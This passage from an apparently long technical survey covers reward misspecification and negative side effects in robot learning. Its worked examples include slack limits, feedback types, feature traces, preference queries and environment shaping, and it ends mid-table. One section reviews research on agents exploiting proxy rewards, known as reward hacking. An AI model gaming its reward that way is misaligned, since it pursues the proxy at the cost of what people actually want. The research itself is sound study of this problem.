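Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore propose that people keep changing the reward. Utility rises at each step if the reward always covers the attributes with the highest sensitivity and the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often people intervene. In the example, somebody has to stop the agent or change its reward when the attributes reach 5.

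Another remedy is for the agent to hold every omitted attribute constant. This prevents the loss, but from this starting point it also prevents any gain, because the squares of diversity and well-being already add up to 98, and the squares of all four attributes can add up to at most 100. Combining the two remedies works better: people reward one attribute with high sensitivity and one with low sensitivity, while the agent holds the rest constant. Revenue and diversity then move from 1 and 7 to 5 and 5, and engagement and well-being do the same in the next round, which brings the total to its maximum of 20. However, an agent would have to hold constant a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

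Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a fixed reward must contain to be safe. They consider rewards that judge only outcomes, and agents capable enough to find the best policy for whatever reward they have. Their lower bound on the number of bits is

(1/p) × D

where p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. D grows with the gap between an acceptable result and the typical result of optimising an arbitrary reward. If p is one in a million, the acceptable level is 0.5 and the typical result is 0.01, D is about 2.3 and the bound is 2.3 million bits. A preference query yields at most one bit, so at 30 seconds each the answers would take more than 19,000 hours.

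The theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. In a second version, similar outcomes can share a value, but the values of different groups remain independent. Using a short feature list means assuming the opposite, that a weight learned in one building applies in the next. If the true reward is a weighted sum of a few known features, the theorem's bound doesn't apply. It is more relevant when the list is incomplete in ways that vary from one situation to another.

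Marklund and colleagues also prove that even a reward with little information can be useful if the agent's optimisation is limited, for example by keeping its policy close to a harmless one. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, combine this idea with worst-case planning. They assume that the true reward has a correlation of r with the proxy in the situations that a reference policy visits, and train the agent for the worst reward that fits. The agent's improvement over the reference policy is then at least

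r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²)

Here p is the agent's average proxy reward, scaled so that the reference policy has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. D measures how differently the agent and the reference policy distribute their time. For p = 1 and D = 4, the guaranteed improvement is 0.14 if r is 0.9. If r is 0.7, the formula gives −0.54, so the agent might do worse than the reference policy. The guarantee covers only agents that stay in situations the reference policy also visits. For an agent that goes elsewhere, the worst case is unbounded, as it would be if the prior set no limit on how bad lava could be.

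In one version of their method, Liu and colleagues consider only rewards that are weighted sums of known features, which avoids preparing the agent for implausible ones. They tested this version and the general one on the traffic and pandemic simulators, and both had better worst-case results than an earlier method that also keeps the agent close to a reference policy. They then judged the agents by worst-case rewards built from the true reward's features, which for the pandemic include the political cost that the proxy omits. The general version lost little, but the restricted version lost much of its advantage, because its agent had been prepared for the worst weights on a list of features that left out political cost.

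## A robot that pushes a box across a rug

A household robot's mistakes are often mild enough that its owner can let one happen and then tell the robot not to repeat it. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, designed a method for such cases. In their main example, a robot has to push a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model of the room includes everything that affects its speed, but the designer overlooked the rug, so the robot dirties it by pushing the box across it. Inverse reward design would make a robot cautious about unfamiliar surfaces in advance, whereas the robot in this example starts with no information about the harm and learns about it from feedback.

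### A separate penalty and a slack

The robot first collects feedback about its actions. It then trains a model to predict the penalty for each action from a few features of the situation. Finally, it replans its route using both the original task reward and the learned penalty.

Saisubramanian and colleagues put the task first and the penalty second, rather than adding the two together. They give the robot a slack, which is the amount of task reward it may give up to reduce harm. Among the plans within the slack, the robot picks the one with the lowest penalty. The slack is in the same units as the task, so nobody has to decide how many minutes a clean rug is worth. If bad feedback produces a wrong penalty, the robot still can't give up more task reward than the slack allows.

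Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps, 4 of them on the rug, and the shortest route that avoids the rug takes 14. Each step costs 1. To find the slack needed to spare the rug completely, an algorithm solves the task as usual, for a reward of −10. It then removes every action that causes harm and solves the task again, for −14. The slack is the difference:

slack = |−10 − (−14)| = 4 steps

If the rug covers the whole floor, no route remains once the harmful actions are removed. The algorithm then returns an infinite slack, and the user has to choose a limit. A user who finds 4 extra steps too many can also choose a smaller slack. With a slack of 2, the robot takes the least harmful route of at most 12 steps, perhaps over a corner of the rug. The robot uses the full slack even for a small benefit, so a generous limit can lead to long detours to avoid one faint mark on the rug.

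In simulated rooms of 15 by 15 cells, the slack needed to avoid all harm was typically no more than 15% of the task's cost. Saisubramanian and colleagues gave the robot between 40% and 100% of that slack. Harm tended to fall as the slack rose, and the task took only slightly longer.

The paper's planning rule is stricter than the total slack suggests. In each state, the robot may choose only actions whose long-run task reward is within (1 − γ) × slack of the best, where γ is the discount per step. With the paper's γ of 0.95, the slack in the example is about 2.2, so the robot may lose at most 0.11 at any one step. The first sideways step towards the clean route loses about 1.2, so a robot that followed the rule literally would stay on the rug. The robots in the experiments did avoid harm, but a designer who uses this rule should check that the calculated slack is large enough.

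### What the feedback records

Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of feedback. In the box-pushing world, the robot is penalised 10 for pushing the box over one type of surface and 5 for pushing it over another. In a driving world, a car that speeds through a puddle is penalised 10 if it splashes a pedestrian and 5 otherwise. The last column of the table covers only box-pushing, because the car can always avoid harm by slowing down.

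| Feedback | Penalty recorded | Result when harm is avoidable | Result when it isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for random situations | 0, 5 or 10 | Large reduction in harm with 500 queries | Similar |
| Strict approval, rejecting any harm | 0 or 10 | Large reduction with 500 queries | Worse |
| Lenient approval, rejecting severe harm only | 0 or 10 | Weaker, because it ignores mild harm | Similar |
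| Corrections during a run | 0 or 10 | Needs the fewest queries | Similar |
| Demonstrations | 0 or 10 | Some harm may remain, even with more demonstrations | As good as the others |
| Exploration in a simulator | 0, 5 or 10 | Works after a reasonable number of runs | As good as exact penalties |

Strict approval does worse when harm is unavoidable because the robot records 10 for both mild and severe harm. If it has to cross either a doormat or a silk rug, it has no reason to choose the doormat.

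A correction gives the robot a lot of information because the robot treats every other action in that state as harmful, but this can mislead it. If going left and going right would both spare the rug and the person says left, the robot still records a penalty of 10 for going right. Corrections also need somebody to watch the robot the whole time. Demonstrations take less supervision, but the robot treats any difference between its own plan and the demonstration as a sign of harm, even if the person just prefers the other side of the table. It also learns nothing about places the person didn't visit.

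### From one rug to another

The penalty model for box-pushing has only two features, whether the robot is pushing the box and what type of surface it is on. Location isn't one of them, so a complaint about the rug in the hall also applies to a rug of the same type in the bedroom. Other features would lead the robot to a different lesson:

| Features in the penalty model | Lesson from one complaint about the hall rug |
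|---|---|
| Location | Don't push the box over that cell |
| Pushing and surface type | Don't push the box over any rug of that type |
| Pushing | Don't push the box anywhere |

Feedback about a single cell is nearly useless if the robot doesn't generalise from it. In *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021) tested robots that only stopped taking the actions people had disapproved of. These robots caused about as much harm as robots without feedback, because they replaced a disapproved action with one that was just as bad or worse. Training a model to generalise from the feedback reduced the harm.

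With pushing as the only feature, the robot may even learn to prefer the rug. Suppose it receives feedback on 100 pushes, 30 of them on the rug with a penalty of 10 each. The feature is the same for all 100 pushes, so the model predicts the average penalty of 3 for each one. The predicted penalty is then 30 for the direct route across the rug, which takes 10 pushes, and 42 for the clean route, which takes 14. The robot stays on the direct route, and more feedback of the same kind won't change that.

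Saisubramanian and colleagues ran this test by removing the feature for surface type in one world and the features for puddles and pedestrians in the other. The robots became worse at avoiding harm under the various kinds of feedback. Like conflicting demonstrations, penalties of 0 and 10 for situations with identical features are a sign that a feature is missing.

### Choosing where to ask and in what form

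In *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, Anand and Saisubramanian (2024) proposed a robot that chooses where to ask for feedback and in what form, because no single kind of feedback is best everywhere. They found that combining two forms often helps, but the best order varies. Demonstrations worked better before corrections in a box-pushing task, but after them in a task with vases. The journal version, by Anand, Nwagwu and colleagues (2026), has the same title and adds a study with a real robot arm.

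To choose where to ask, the robot groups states with similar features. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the latest answers for each group differ from its model's predictions. It then asks more of its next questions about groups with larger differences, and at least one about every group. A short feature list keeps this manageable. For example, in a simulated city where the robot may damage grass, the features allow only three kinds of ground: concrete, dry grass and grass with a puddle.

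To choose the form, the robot gives each format a score and picks the highest:

score = (chance of an answer) / (V × effort) + √(log t / n)

Here t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of answers received in that format. V is how much the model's predictions still differ from those answers after training. Anand and colleagues call V the information gain, but the formula divides by V, so it favours formats whose answers the model can reproduce. The second term favours formats that the robot has rarely used.

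Suppose the robot has received 8 approvals and 1 correction by round 10. A person answers approval questions 90% of the time, at an effort of 1, and gives corrections 60% of the time, at an effort of 3. If V is 0.5 for both, approval scores 2.3 and correction scores 1.9, so the robot asks for approval. If V for approval were 0.8, approval would score 1.7, and the robot would ask for a correction.

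Anand and colleagues tested the method in three simulated worlds. A robot crosses a city with grass and puddles, runs past vases that stand on carpet or hard floor, or pushes a box through hazard zones. In the third world, it can avoid harm by wrapping the box first, at a cost of 1. In all three worlds, the adaptive method caused about as much harm as the least harmful alternative, or less. The table shows the average cost of the task itself (lower is better).

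| Robot | City | Vases | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores side effects | 36.1 | 36.0 | 39.8 |
| Picks the format by the person's reliability | 40.1 | 37.4 | 42.2 |
| Adaptive method | 64.8 | 52.7 | 48.3 |
| Knows the true penalties | 51.4 | 54.5 | 44.6 |

Anand and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't affect the task substantially, but this is hard to accept for the city, where the task cost rose by 79% and was 26% higher than for a robot that knew the true penalties. The method adds the learned penalty to the task reward with equal weight, so it sets no limit on how much detours can add to the task cost.

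In the study with the arm, 30 people taught it to deliver a plush toy and a rigid box past fragile and sturdy objects. Hitting a glass vase counted as mild harm with the toy and severe harm with the box. The average penalty was 3.83 with the adaptive method, 10.50 when the arm asked only for demonstrations, and 11.55 when it asked in random places, so choosing where to ask mattered about as much as choosing the format. The method that picks the format by the person's reliability scored 5.00, but the difference of 1.17 between it and the adaptive method is about one standard error and could be due to chance. Participants also rated the workload slightly lower with the adaptive method than with the reliability-based one, but the difference was not significant.

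### Asking which features may change

A robot can ask for permission before it acts, instead of learning about harm from feedback on its actions. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) distinguishes three kinds of features that a robot could change: free, locked and unknown. The robot may change free features, such as its own location, but must never change locked ones. It treats unknown features as locked until the user says it may change them.

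In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch quickly. The shortest route would dirty a carpet, and the others go through a closed door, with boxes in the way that may hold something fragile. Here are the routes with invented step counts, plus a long one that changes nothing:

| Route | Steps | Features it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Across the carpet | 4 | Carpet |
| Through the door, moving box 1 | 6 | Door, box 1 |
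| Through the door, moving box 2 | 7 | Door, box 2 |
| Through the door, around the boxes | 9 | Door |
| The long way | 12 | None |

The robot first works out which features are worth asking about. It plans as if it were allowed to change every unknown feature and finds the route across the carpet. It then plans again with the carpet locked, which adds the door and box 1 to its list, and repeats this until no new features appear. It never lists another door and a third box because no best plan would change them, so it needn't ask about them.

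Suppose the user will answer one query about two features. For each pair of features, the robot calculates how many more steps it would take, in the worst case, than if it had asked about the best other pair. This number is the pair's maximum regret, and the robot asks about the pair with the lowest maximum regret.

| Query | Worst case | Steps after the answer | Steps with the best query | Regret |
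|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carpet and door | Only the door and box 1 are free | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| Carpet and box 1 | Only the door and box 1 are free | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Door and box 1 | Only the carpet is free | 12 | 4 | 8 |

The other three pairs have a regret of 6 or 8, so the robot asks about the carpet and the door. It doesn't need the probability of each answer, but it may use a question on something the user would almost certainly forbid.

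Zhang and colleagues tested their algorithm on 1,500 random layouts of a 6-by-6 grid with 10 carpets. Like an exhaustive search, it found the query with the lowest maximum regret every time, but it was much faster. A greedy method, which builds the query step by step, often did as well for short queries. It did worse when there were more features to choose from, and the gap was largest when the robot could ask about 4 out of 10 relevant features.

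If a feature is locked, the designer doesn't have to decide whether changing it is harmful. But the carpet still has to be on the list of features, and the robot must know which actions would dirty it. The robot in the box-pushing example couldn't lock the rug, because its model omits it.

### A penalty or a constraint

A lock is a constraint, so no gain in speed can justify breaking it. A large enough gain can outweigh a penalty added to the task reward. A slack sets a firm limit on how much task performance the robot can give up, and the robot reduces harm only as far as that limit allows. The rules differ most when the clean route is long. In the table, the direct route still takes 10 steps, including 4 pushes over the rug at a penalty of 10 each, so its steps and penalties add up to 50 under the penalty rule.

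| Shortest clean route | Slack of 4 steps | Penalty | Constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 steps | Avoids the rug | Avoids the rug | Avoids the rug |
| 30 steps | Crosses | Avoids the rug | Avoids the rug |
| 60 steps | Crosses | Crosses | Avoids the rug |
| None | Crosses | Crosses | Doesn't deliver the box |

The case for a penalty is that people accept some harm to get things done. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein surveyed 180 people about a household robot that might, for example, spray water on a wall while cleaning the floor. About 77% were willing to tolerate such side effects. Few owners would want the robot to take 60 steps to spare a rug, or to refuse the job because the rug covers the whole floor. A penalty also lets the robot choose the milder of two harms, while a lock rules out both.

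The advantage of a constraint is that its protection doesn't depend on how much the task is worth. Suppose the owner is in a hurry and raises the penalty per step from 1 to 5. The direct route now has a total penalty of 90 (50 for steps and 40 for the rug), while the 30-step clean route has a penalty of 150. A robot with a rug penalty instead of a constraint therefore starts crossing the rug, although the owner hasn't decided that the rug matters less. If a glass bowl or a pet were in the way instead, the owner would probably want a rule that applies even when they are in a hurry.

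Errors in a learned cost affect the two rules differently. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) train an agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its total cost under a limit. The cost is 1 for an unsafe action and 0 for a safe one, and the agent learns it from feedback on stretches of a run. An evaluator marks a stretch as unsafe if any action in it is unsafe. The method gives every action the label of its stretch, then counts an action as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe stretches than in safe ones.

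This makes the learned cost too high in some places. Suppose the robot usually passes through a doorway just before it reaches the rug, so the doorway appears in 8 unsafe stretches and 3 safe ones. The method therefore counts the doorway as unsafe too. A penalty would make the robot take some unnecessary detours, while a constraint that allows no unsafe actions would keep it from ever using the doorway and might leave it unable to deliver the box. Shorter stretches reduce the error but require more answers.

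The error is at least on the safe side. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with enough feedback about every action, an agent that stays under the limit on the learned cost also stays under it on the true cost. In practice, a neural network estimates the cost from limited data, so this isn't guaranteed. In seven simulated tasks where any unsafe action broke the constraint, the violation rate was always below 2%, and it was below 1% in six of them. For a simulated running robot, the average reward was 24% lower than in the best run of an agent that knew the true cost. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 40, the average cost was 41.25. The agent that knew the true cost averaged 41.67, so inaccurate feedback wasn't the only reason for going over the limit.

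Penalties are sensitive to errors as well. In tests by Saisubramanian and colleagues, a robot that added a weighted, learned penalty to its task reward did poorly however much feedback it received. With a perfect model of the harm, a robot using the same approach sometimes did nearly as well as one that knew everything. The tests used only weights below 1, so a larger weight might have worked better. But the comparison suggests that a designer with an imperfect penalty should consider a slack before a weighted sum.

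A robot can combine these rules, with a constraint for the glass bowl and a penalty or slack for the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues designed their ranking for side effects that aren't dangerous, and note that avoiding dangerous ones may have to take priority over the task.

### Covering the rug

The owner can also change the room instead of the robot. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein call this environment shaping. The robot shows the owner some of its planned routes, and the owner picks the change with the highest net benefit:

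benefit = reduction in the penalty − cost of the change

In their box-pushing world, a protective sheet costs 0.2 per unit of area, removing the rug costs 0.4 per unit, and each push over the rug incurs a penalty of 5. If the rug covers 12 units and the robot's route crosses it in 4 pushes, the total penalty is 20. Avoiding that penalty with a sheet costs 2.4, for a net benefit of 17.6. Removing the rug costs 4.8, for a net benefit of 15.2, so the owner should buy the sheet. The benefit is even greater if the robot makes the trip every day, because the owner pays for the sheet only once.

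The robot doesn't need a rug feature for this to work, and it keeps its original route. The sheet also helps when the rug covers the whole floor, where feedback alone can't prevent the harm. In simulation, seeing at most five of the robot's routes was enough to choose a change that avoided all harm. In the survey, 74% of participants were willing to lay a sheet for a household robot, and 64% of those would pay $10 for it.

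The owner still has to notice the harm and be able to change the room. A change that helps with one task can also interfere with another, for instance if the owner moves a vase into a corner that a cleaning robot has to reach.

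## A robot arm that carries coffee past a laptop

The box-pushing robot could learn to spare other rugs because surface type was already one of its features. A robot arm that carries coffee across a desk may have no feature for the laptop it passes over. Its owner can push the arm aside, but without one the robot may misread the push. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert et al., 2021) proposed that the owner first teach the robot the missing feature and then its weight.

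### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

The robot first has to detect that a feature is missing. In a longer paper from 2022, Bobu and colleagues do this by comparing the owner's push with the smallest push that would have changed the known features by the same amount. The robot's confidence in its feature list is proportional to

1 / (force² − smallest sufficient force²)

Suppose the robot's only features are the cup's tilt and its height above the table, and the owner pushes the arm sideways with a force of 5. The push also lowers the arm a little, but a downward force of 1 would have lowered it as much. The robot's confidence that its features explain the push is then proportional to 1/(5² − 1²), or 1/24. If distance to the laptop were also a feature, the smallest sufficient force might be 4.8, and the confidence would be about 12 times higher. When the confidence falls below a threshold,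 the robot asks the owner for feature traces.

To give a feature trace, the owner moves the arm from a place where the feature is strong to a place where it is absent. For the laptop, they start with the cup directly above it and move the cup away until they are comfortable with the distance, then repeat this from other heights and in other directions. Ordinary demonstrations rarely contain this information, because someone showing a robot how to carry coffee will not hold the cup over a laptop.

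A neural network φ then learns to give every state a number that falls along each trace. The Bradley–Terry formula, applied to φ instead of the whole reward, turns the values of two states s and s′ into the probability P(s > s′) that s has the higher one. The training loss has two terms:

loss = −Σ log P(s > s′) − λ Σ [log P(s > s′) + log P(s′ > s)]

The first sum covers pairs of states from the same trace, where s comes before s′. If the network gives 2 to the earlier state and 0 to the later one, P is 88% and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it gives both the same value, the pair adds 0.69. The second sum pairs the starting points of different traces, and also their end points. It is smallest when the two values in each pair are equal. Without this sum, the network could score one trace from 5 down to 4 and another from 1 down to 0, even though both start above the laptop. The number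 λ sets the balance between the two sums.

A few traces produce many comparisons. Ten traces of 31 states each give 4,650 ordered pairs, plus 90 pairs of starting and end points. Neighbouring states are very similar, so these pairs provide much less information than 4,740 separate answers would, but the owner only has to move the arm ten times.

The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of 0, then uses the original push to update the weight. If the push lowers the trajectory's total for closeness to the laptop from 6 to 2, and the learning rate is 0.5, the weight moves from 0 to −2. The robot then plans a new path.

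Bobu and colleagues tested the method on a real arm with seven joints. Four traces were enough to learn height above the table or closeness to a laptop, but a feature that also discouraged passing between two objects came out blurred. They then removed one feature at a time from the robot's list and compared their method with a neural network that learned a reward from demonstrations and raw positions. Their method came closer to the true reward for every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more states than the traces.

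Chance correlations between positions and orientations made it difficult to train the network on both together, so the researchers gave it only one or the other. Somebody therefore had to know which of the two the missing feature depended on.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds also taught three features each by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. Their features were less accurate than an expert's but much better than random ones. With one of these features added to a list of known ones, the robot still learned a better reward than the neural network did from an expert's demonstrations. But in the 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues found no reliable advantage when novices taught every feature in the reward. The participants also didn't have to discover the harm, because the researchers told them which feature to teach.

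In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021), Katz, Maleki and colleagues used a method that doesn't require anyone to identify the missing feature. They asked 15 drivers 100 preference queries each about a simulated car, and used the answers to train one extra feature alongside four hand-written ones. The extra feature improved predictions of new answers by between 2% and 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. But it captured several aspects of driving, so, as with MORAL's learned terms, a designer can't weight them separately.

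### Finding the features that demonstrations neglect

Even if distance to the laptop is on the list, demonstrations may not settle its weight. A person guiding the arm has to keep the cup upright, keep it low and avoid other people, and may pay little attention to the laptop. *Robots That Know What to Ask*, from May 2026, detects such underspecified features by how much they vary. Here are five invented demonstrations:

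| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt of the cup (degrees) | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Distance to the laptop (cm) | 10 | 35 | 22 | 50 | 18 | 247 |

The two variances have different units, so the robot can't compare them directly. Instead, it simulates demonstrators who attend to a feature and others who ignore it, and records how much the feature varies for each group. Suppose the laptop feature's variance averages 60 when demonstrators attend to it and 250 when they don't. Under the chi-squared distribution that the paper fits to these variances, a variance of 247 is about 30 times as likely if the person ignored the laptop as if they attended to it.

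The robot makes this comparison for every possible set of neglected features. There are 16 such sets for four features and 256 for eight, so the language model GPT-5.2 first removes the features that don't matter for the task. In the simulated experiments, the four task features were distance to the laptop, height above the table, distance to a person and how upright the cup was. The four distractors were the distances to an apple, a bowl, a fork and a marker.

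The screening keeps the robot from asking about the apple, but it could also remove a feature needed to prevent a serious harm. The model's instructions are to keep a feature only if ignoring it would "commonly lead to a clearly undesirable outcome", and to drop doubtful cases. If the arm catches a cable once in fifty trips, the model might drop distance to the cable as a feature.

High variance has two possible explanations, since the person may not care about the laptop or may care but not have managed to show it. The paper models this by giving each feature its own reliability βᵢ alongside its weight wᵢ:

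P(trajectory) ∝ exp(β₁w₁φ₁ + β₂w₂φ₂ + …)

If β for the laptop is close to 0, every value of w gives the demonstrations the same probability, so the robot can't learn the weight for distance to the laptop from them. It tells the person that it is uncertain about this feature and asks for demonstrations that focus on it. It then learns that weight from the new demonstrations and the other weights from the old ones.

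In simulation, the robot started with 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two task features, then received up to five targeted ones. It generally recovered the true reward faster than robots that asked about random features. The gain was smallest when the demonstrations neglected height above the table, because trajectories that did well on the other three features often kept the cup low anyway.

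Twelve people then taught a real arm. Before each set of demonstrations, the arm gave no guidance, showed its current behaviour, or named the feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature raised the reward by about 2% of the range between the worst and best test trajectories, while the other two conditions lowered it by nearly 2%. The workload was about the same in all three conditions, and participants had no clear favourite.

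How the learner used the demonstrations seems to have mattered more than the demonstrations themselves. When the researchers treated the demonstrations from the named-feature condition as equally reliable on every feature, the reward fell by about 2% there too. When they applied the special reliabilities in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. So the main benefit of naming a feature may be that the learner knows what the person was attending to.

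Participants also understood the request in two ways. Some showed the arm a safe working distance from the laptop, which brought it closer than before, while others moved the arm as far away as they could. A robot that names a feature should therefore also ask what the person wants done about it.

### Why a missing feature goes undetected

The variance check covers only the features on the candidate list. Suppose a phone lies near the laptop and no feature measures the distance to it. The robot can't compute a variance for that distance, so it can't flag the phone or ask about it. If the demonstrator steers around the phone, the distance to the laptop may vary more, and the robot will ask about the laptop instead, which leaves the phone unprotected even if the answer is correct.

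Tracking uncertainty about the weights doesn't solve this. Suppose three sets of weights give one demonstration probabilities of 40%, 20% and 20%, and give another 0.04%, 0.02% and 0.02%. If the robot starts with equal belief in all three sets, either demonstration leaves it with beliefs of 50%, 25% and 25%, because Bayes' rule divides by the total. The robot is equally confident in both cases, even though none of the weights explains the second demonstration well.

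The confidence estimate from Bobu and colleagues' work on misspecified hypotheses keeps the information that this division removes, so it could react to the phone. But they warn that the more a robot's hypotheses can express, the more easily one of them will explain an input by accident. The robot may then need many varied inputs to find that no single hypothesis explains them all. A longer list of candidate features therefore makes a missing feature less likely but harder to detect.

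The variance check can also miss a listed feature if that feature hardly varies. If the laptop stands at the far end of the desk in every demonstration, its distance might always be about 80 cm, as if the demonstrator had paid careful attention to it. The robot would then trust demonstrations that contain almost no information about laptops. *Robots That Know What to Ask* names such poor coverage as a cause of underspecified features, but its simulations test only inattentive demonstrators.

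### Asking for preferences instead of demonstrations

A person who struggled to demonstrate a safe distance the first time may struggle again. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker et al., October 2026) uses the same diagnosis to choose preference queries, so the person only has to compare two trajectories.

The robot forms beliefs about the weights from the demonstrations, then uses the diagnosis to edit those beliefs. For a well-taught feature such as the cup's tilt, it keeps its belief. For an underspecified feature such as distance to the laptop, it discards its belief and treats all weights as equally plausible. For an irrelevant feature such as the apple, it concentrates its belief near zero, more tightly if the language model consistently classifies the feature as irrelevant. Merker and colleagues call the result an informed prior.

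The robot then picks the query with the highest expected information gain. Suppose it assigns equal probability to two sets of weights, one under which the person picks trajectory A 90% of the time and one under which they pick it 10% of the time. Both answers are then equally likely, so the robot has 1 bit of uncertainty about the answer. About 0.47 bits of that comes from noise in the person's choices, so the query is expected to yield 0.53 bits about the weights. If every plausible set of weights gives A a 90% chance, the query yields no information about them. A pair of identical trajectories also scores zero, whereas MORAL's rule gives such a pair its top score.

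The informed prior is flat only for the underspecified features, so the most informative queries are the ones that vary those features. Across 20 simulated set-ups, the method beat standard preference learning by 13.0% after 5 queries and 11.3% after 10. The largest gap was 30.8%, after 4 queries in a scene with a stove, where the demonstrations had left two features underspecified: the distance to a person and whether a sharp utensil pointed at that person.

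In a study with 12 people, the informed prior and telling participants which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward, and using both worked best. Naming the feature also made the questions easier and reduced the reported workload from about 25 to 17 on a 100-point scale. Participants reported much less physical effort than the people who gave targeted demonstrations in the earlier study (3.8 against 31.7), but the difference in overall workload was not significant. The robot always received the correct diagnosis, so this study doesn't show what happens when the diagnosis is wrong.

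If the robot misdiagnoses the cup's tilt as underspecified, it discards what it learned from the demonstrations and has to learn the tilt's weight again. If the language model labels a harmful feature irrelevant, the robot's initial estimate of that feature's weight is near zero, so it is unlikely to ask about the feature.

Telling people what to focus on can also reduce performance after a few queries. An answer about the laptop alone doesn't show how the laptop compares with a spill. The method limits the length of the weight vector to 1, so if the laptop's weight grows to 0.95, the weight for keeping the cup upright can be at most 0.31. In simulations with one underspecified feature, the reward peaked after a few such queries and then declined. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot's uncertainty falls, but haven't tested this.

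They also tried the method on a real arm carrying a knife through a kitchen. The task features were distance to a cat, distance to the stove and how directly the blade pointed at the cat, and the distractors were a mug, a Lego block and a Rubik's cube. When the demonstrations did not take the cat into account, an arm with standard preference learning still carried the knife much closer to the cat after 10 queries. With the informed prior, the arm stayed clear of both the cat and the stove and pointed the knife away from the cat.

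When the demonstrations had neglected only the blade's direction, standard learning and even random queries did about as well. Trajectories in this kitchen varied widely in direction, so almost any comparison was informative. Few trajectories stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so comparisons that taught the arm to balance the two were rarer.

Another problem in the kitchen was that the stove feature measured the arm's distance from the centre of the cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the edge of the stove and still be recorded as a safe distance away.

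### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A single push on the arm usually changes several features at once. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, also from October, keep the arm's path fixed and let the person move the objects instead. Suppose a second cup stands beside the laptop:

| Quantity (cm) | Original scene | After pushing the arm | After moving the laptop |
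|---|---|---|---|
| Arm to laptop | 5 | 30 | 30 |
| Arm to second cup | 10 | 35 | 10 |
| Arm to edge of table | 40 | 15 | 40 |
| Length of path | 90 | 120 | 90 |

The push changes all four quantities, so any of them could be the reason for it, whereas moving the laptop changes only the first. A person can also use an edit to express a preference about two objects, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the laptop, which they could not show by moving the arm.

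Ngui and colleagues adapted feature traces to this kind of input. In their relational model, a network computes a score from the arm's position relative to each object and the object's type and attributes, such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. Moving the laptop to the left therefore changes the input in the same way as moving the arm to the right. They also tried graph networks, which can learn relations between the objects themselves.

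With the second cup beside the laptop, no model could learn from arm movements that only the laptop mattered, and all of them heavily penalised the area where both objects had stood. When the traces moved the laptop and left the cup in place, the relational model learned a feature close to the true one. The original feature-trace method couldn't link the harm to the laptop, and the graph networks made the arm avoid too wide an area. One reason may be that an edit shows which object matters but not which relation. Moving the laptop also takes it further from the second cup, and a graph network can learn from that change instead of the intended one.

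The researchers made all the traces themselves and haven't yet run a user study. Edits are also practical only for things a person can move, or in a virtual copy of the room. Ngui and colleagues use a virtual copy, where the person can also swap a full cup for an empty one.

### A laptop that matters only when the cup is open

The arm needs to avoid the laptop when it carries an open cup, but not when the cup is sealed. A linear reward with one feature for closeness to the laptop can't express this difference, because it penalises closeness equally in both cases. Separate terms for speed and distance couldn't protect people in a crowded corridor for the same reason. The reward needs a conditional feature, such as closeness multiplied by 1 for an open cup and 0 for a sealed one.

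Ngui and colleagues taught the robot this condition through arm movements. They gave it ordinary traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed cup, along which the feature should stay constant. The original feature-trace method has no input for whether the cup is open, so it learned the same feature for both. In these tests, the graph networks reached almost zero error for the closed cup, better than the relational model, which had handled edits best.

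The condition can also vary by degree. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) studied an arm for which distance to the laptop matters more as the cup gets fuller, and distance to the stove matters more as the stove gets hotter. A network reshapes each feature using two-state comparisons like those described earlier for speed, with "equal" also allowed as an answer. Ideally, the network gives all distances from a cold stove the same value and distances from a hot stove very different values.

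Once the robot has learned the reshaped features, it can reuse them in new rewards with different weights. In simulation, the robot needed a tenth as many preference queries as methods that learned the effects of context implicitly. All the methods first used the same number of training queries, 100 or 300 depending on the experiment.

However, the learned features didn't become fully flat when the cup was empty or the stove was off, because random training pairs rarely covered those cases. The arm could then detour around a laptop that was in no danger. With a full cup, the network gave low values to most distances from the laptop, including some that should have counted as safe.

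Twelve people taught such features in a user study, and their ratings of the results levelled off between 50 and 100 queries. Six wanted broadly the same relation between a utensil's sharpness and its distance from a person, while the other six described five variations. A designer who writes the conditional feature in advance would therefore get it wrong for some users, even with the right sensor and a sensible weight.

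### What somebody has to know in advance

Language instructions can replace part of the feature list. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) trains a robot on demonstrations paired with short instructions such as "Stay away from the laptop". Each state consists of 19 numbers for the positions and orientations of the arm, table, laptop and person. A language model marks the numbers that matter for the instruction. Training then adds noise to the other numbers and penalises any resulting change in the learned reward. If the person says only "Stay away", the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path to work out what the person was avoiding. The method needed up to 4.7 times less data than earlier methods that combined demonstrations with language.

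| Method | What the robot needs beforehand | What the person has to do |
|---|---|---|
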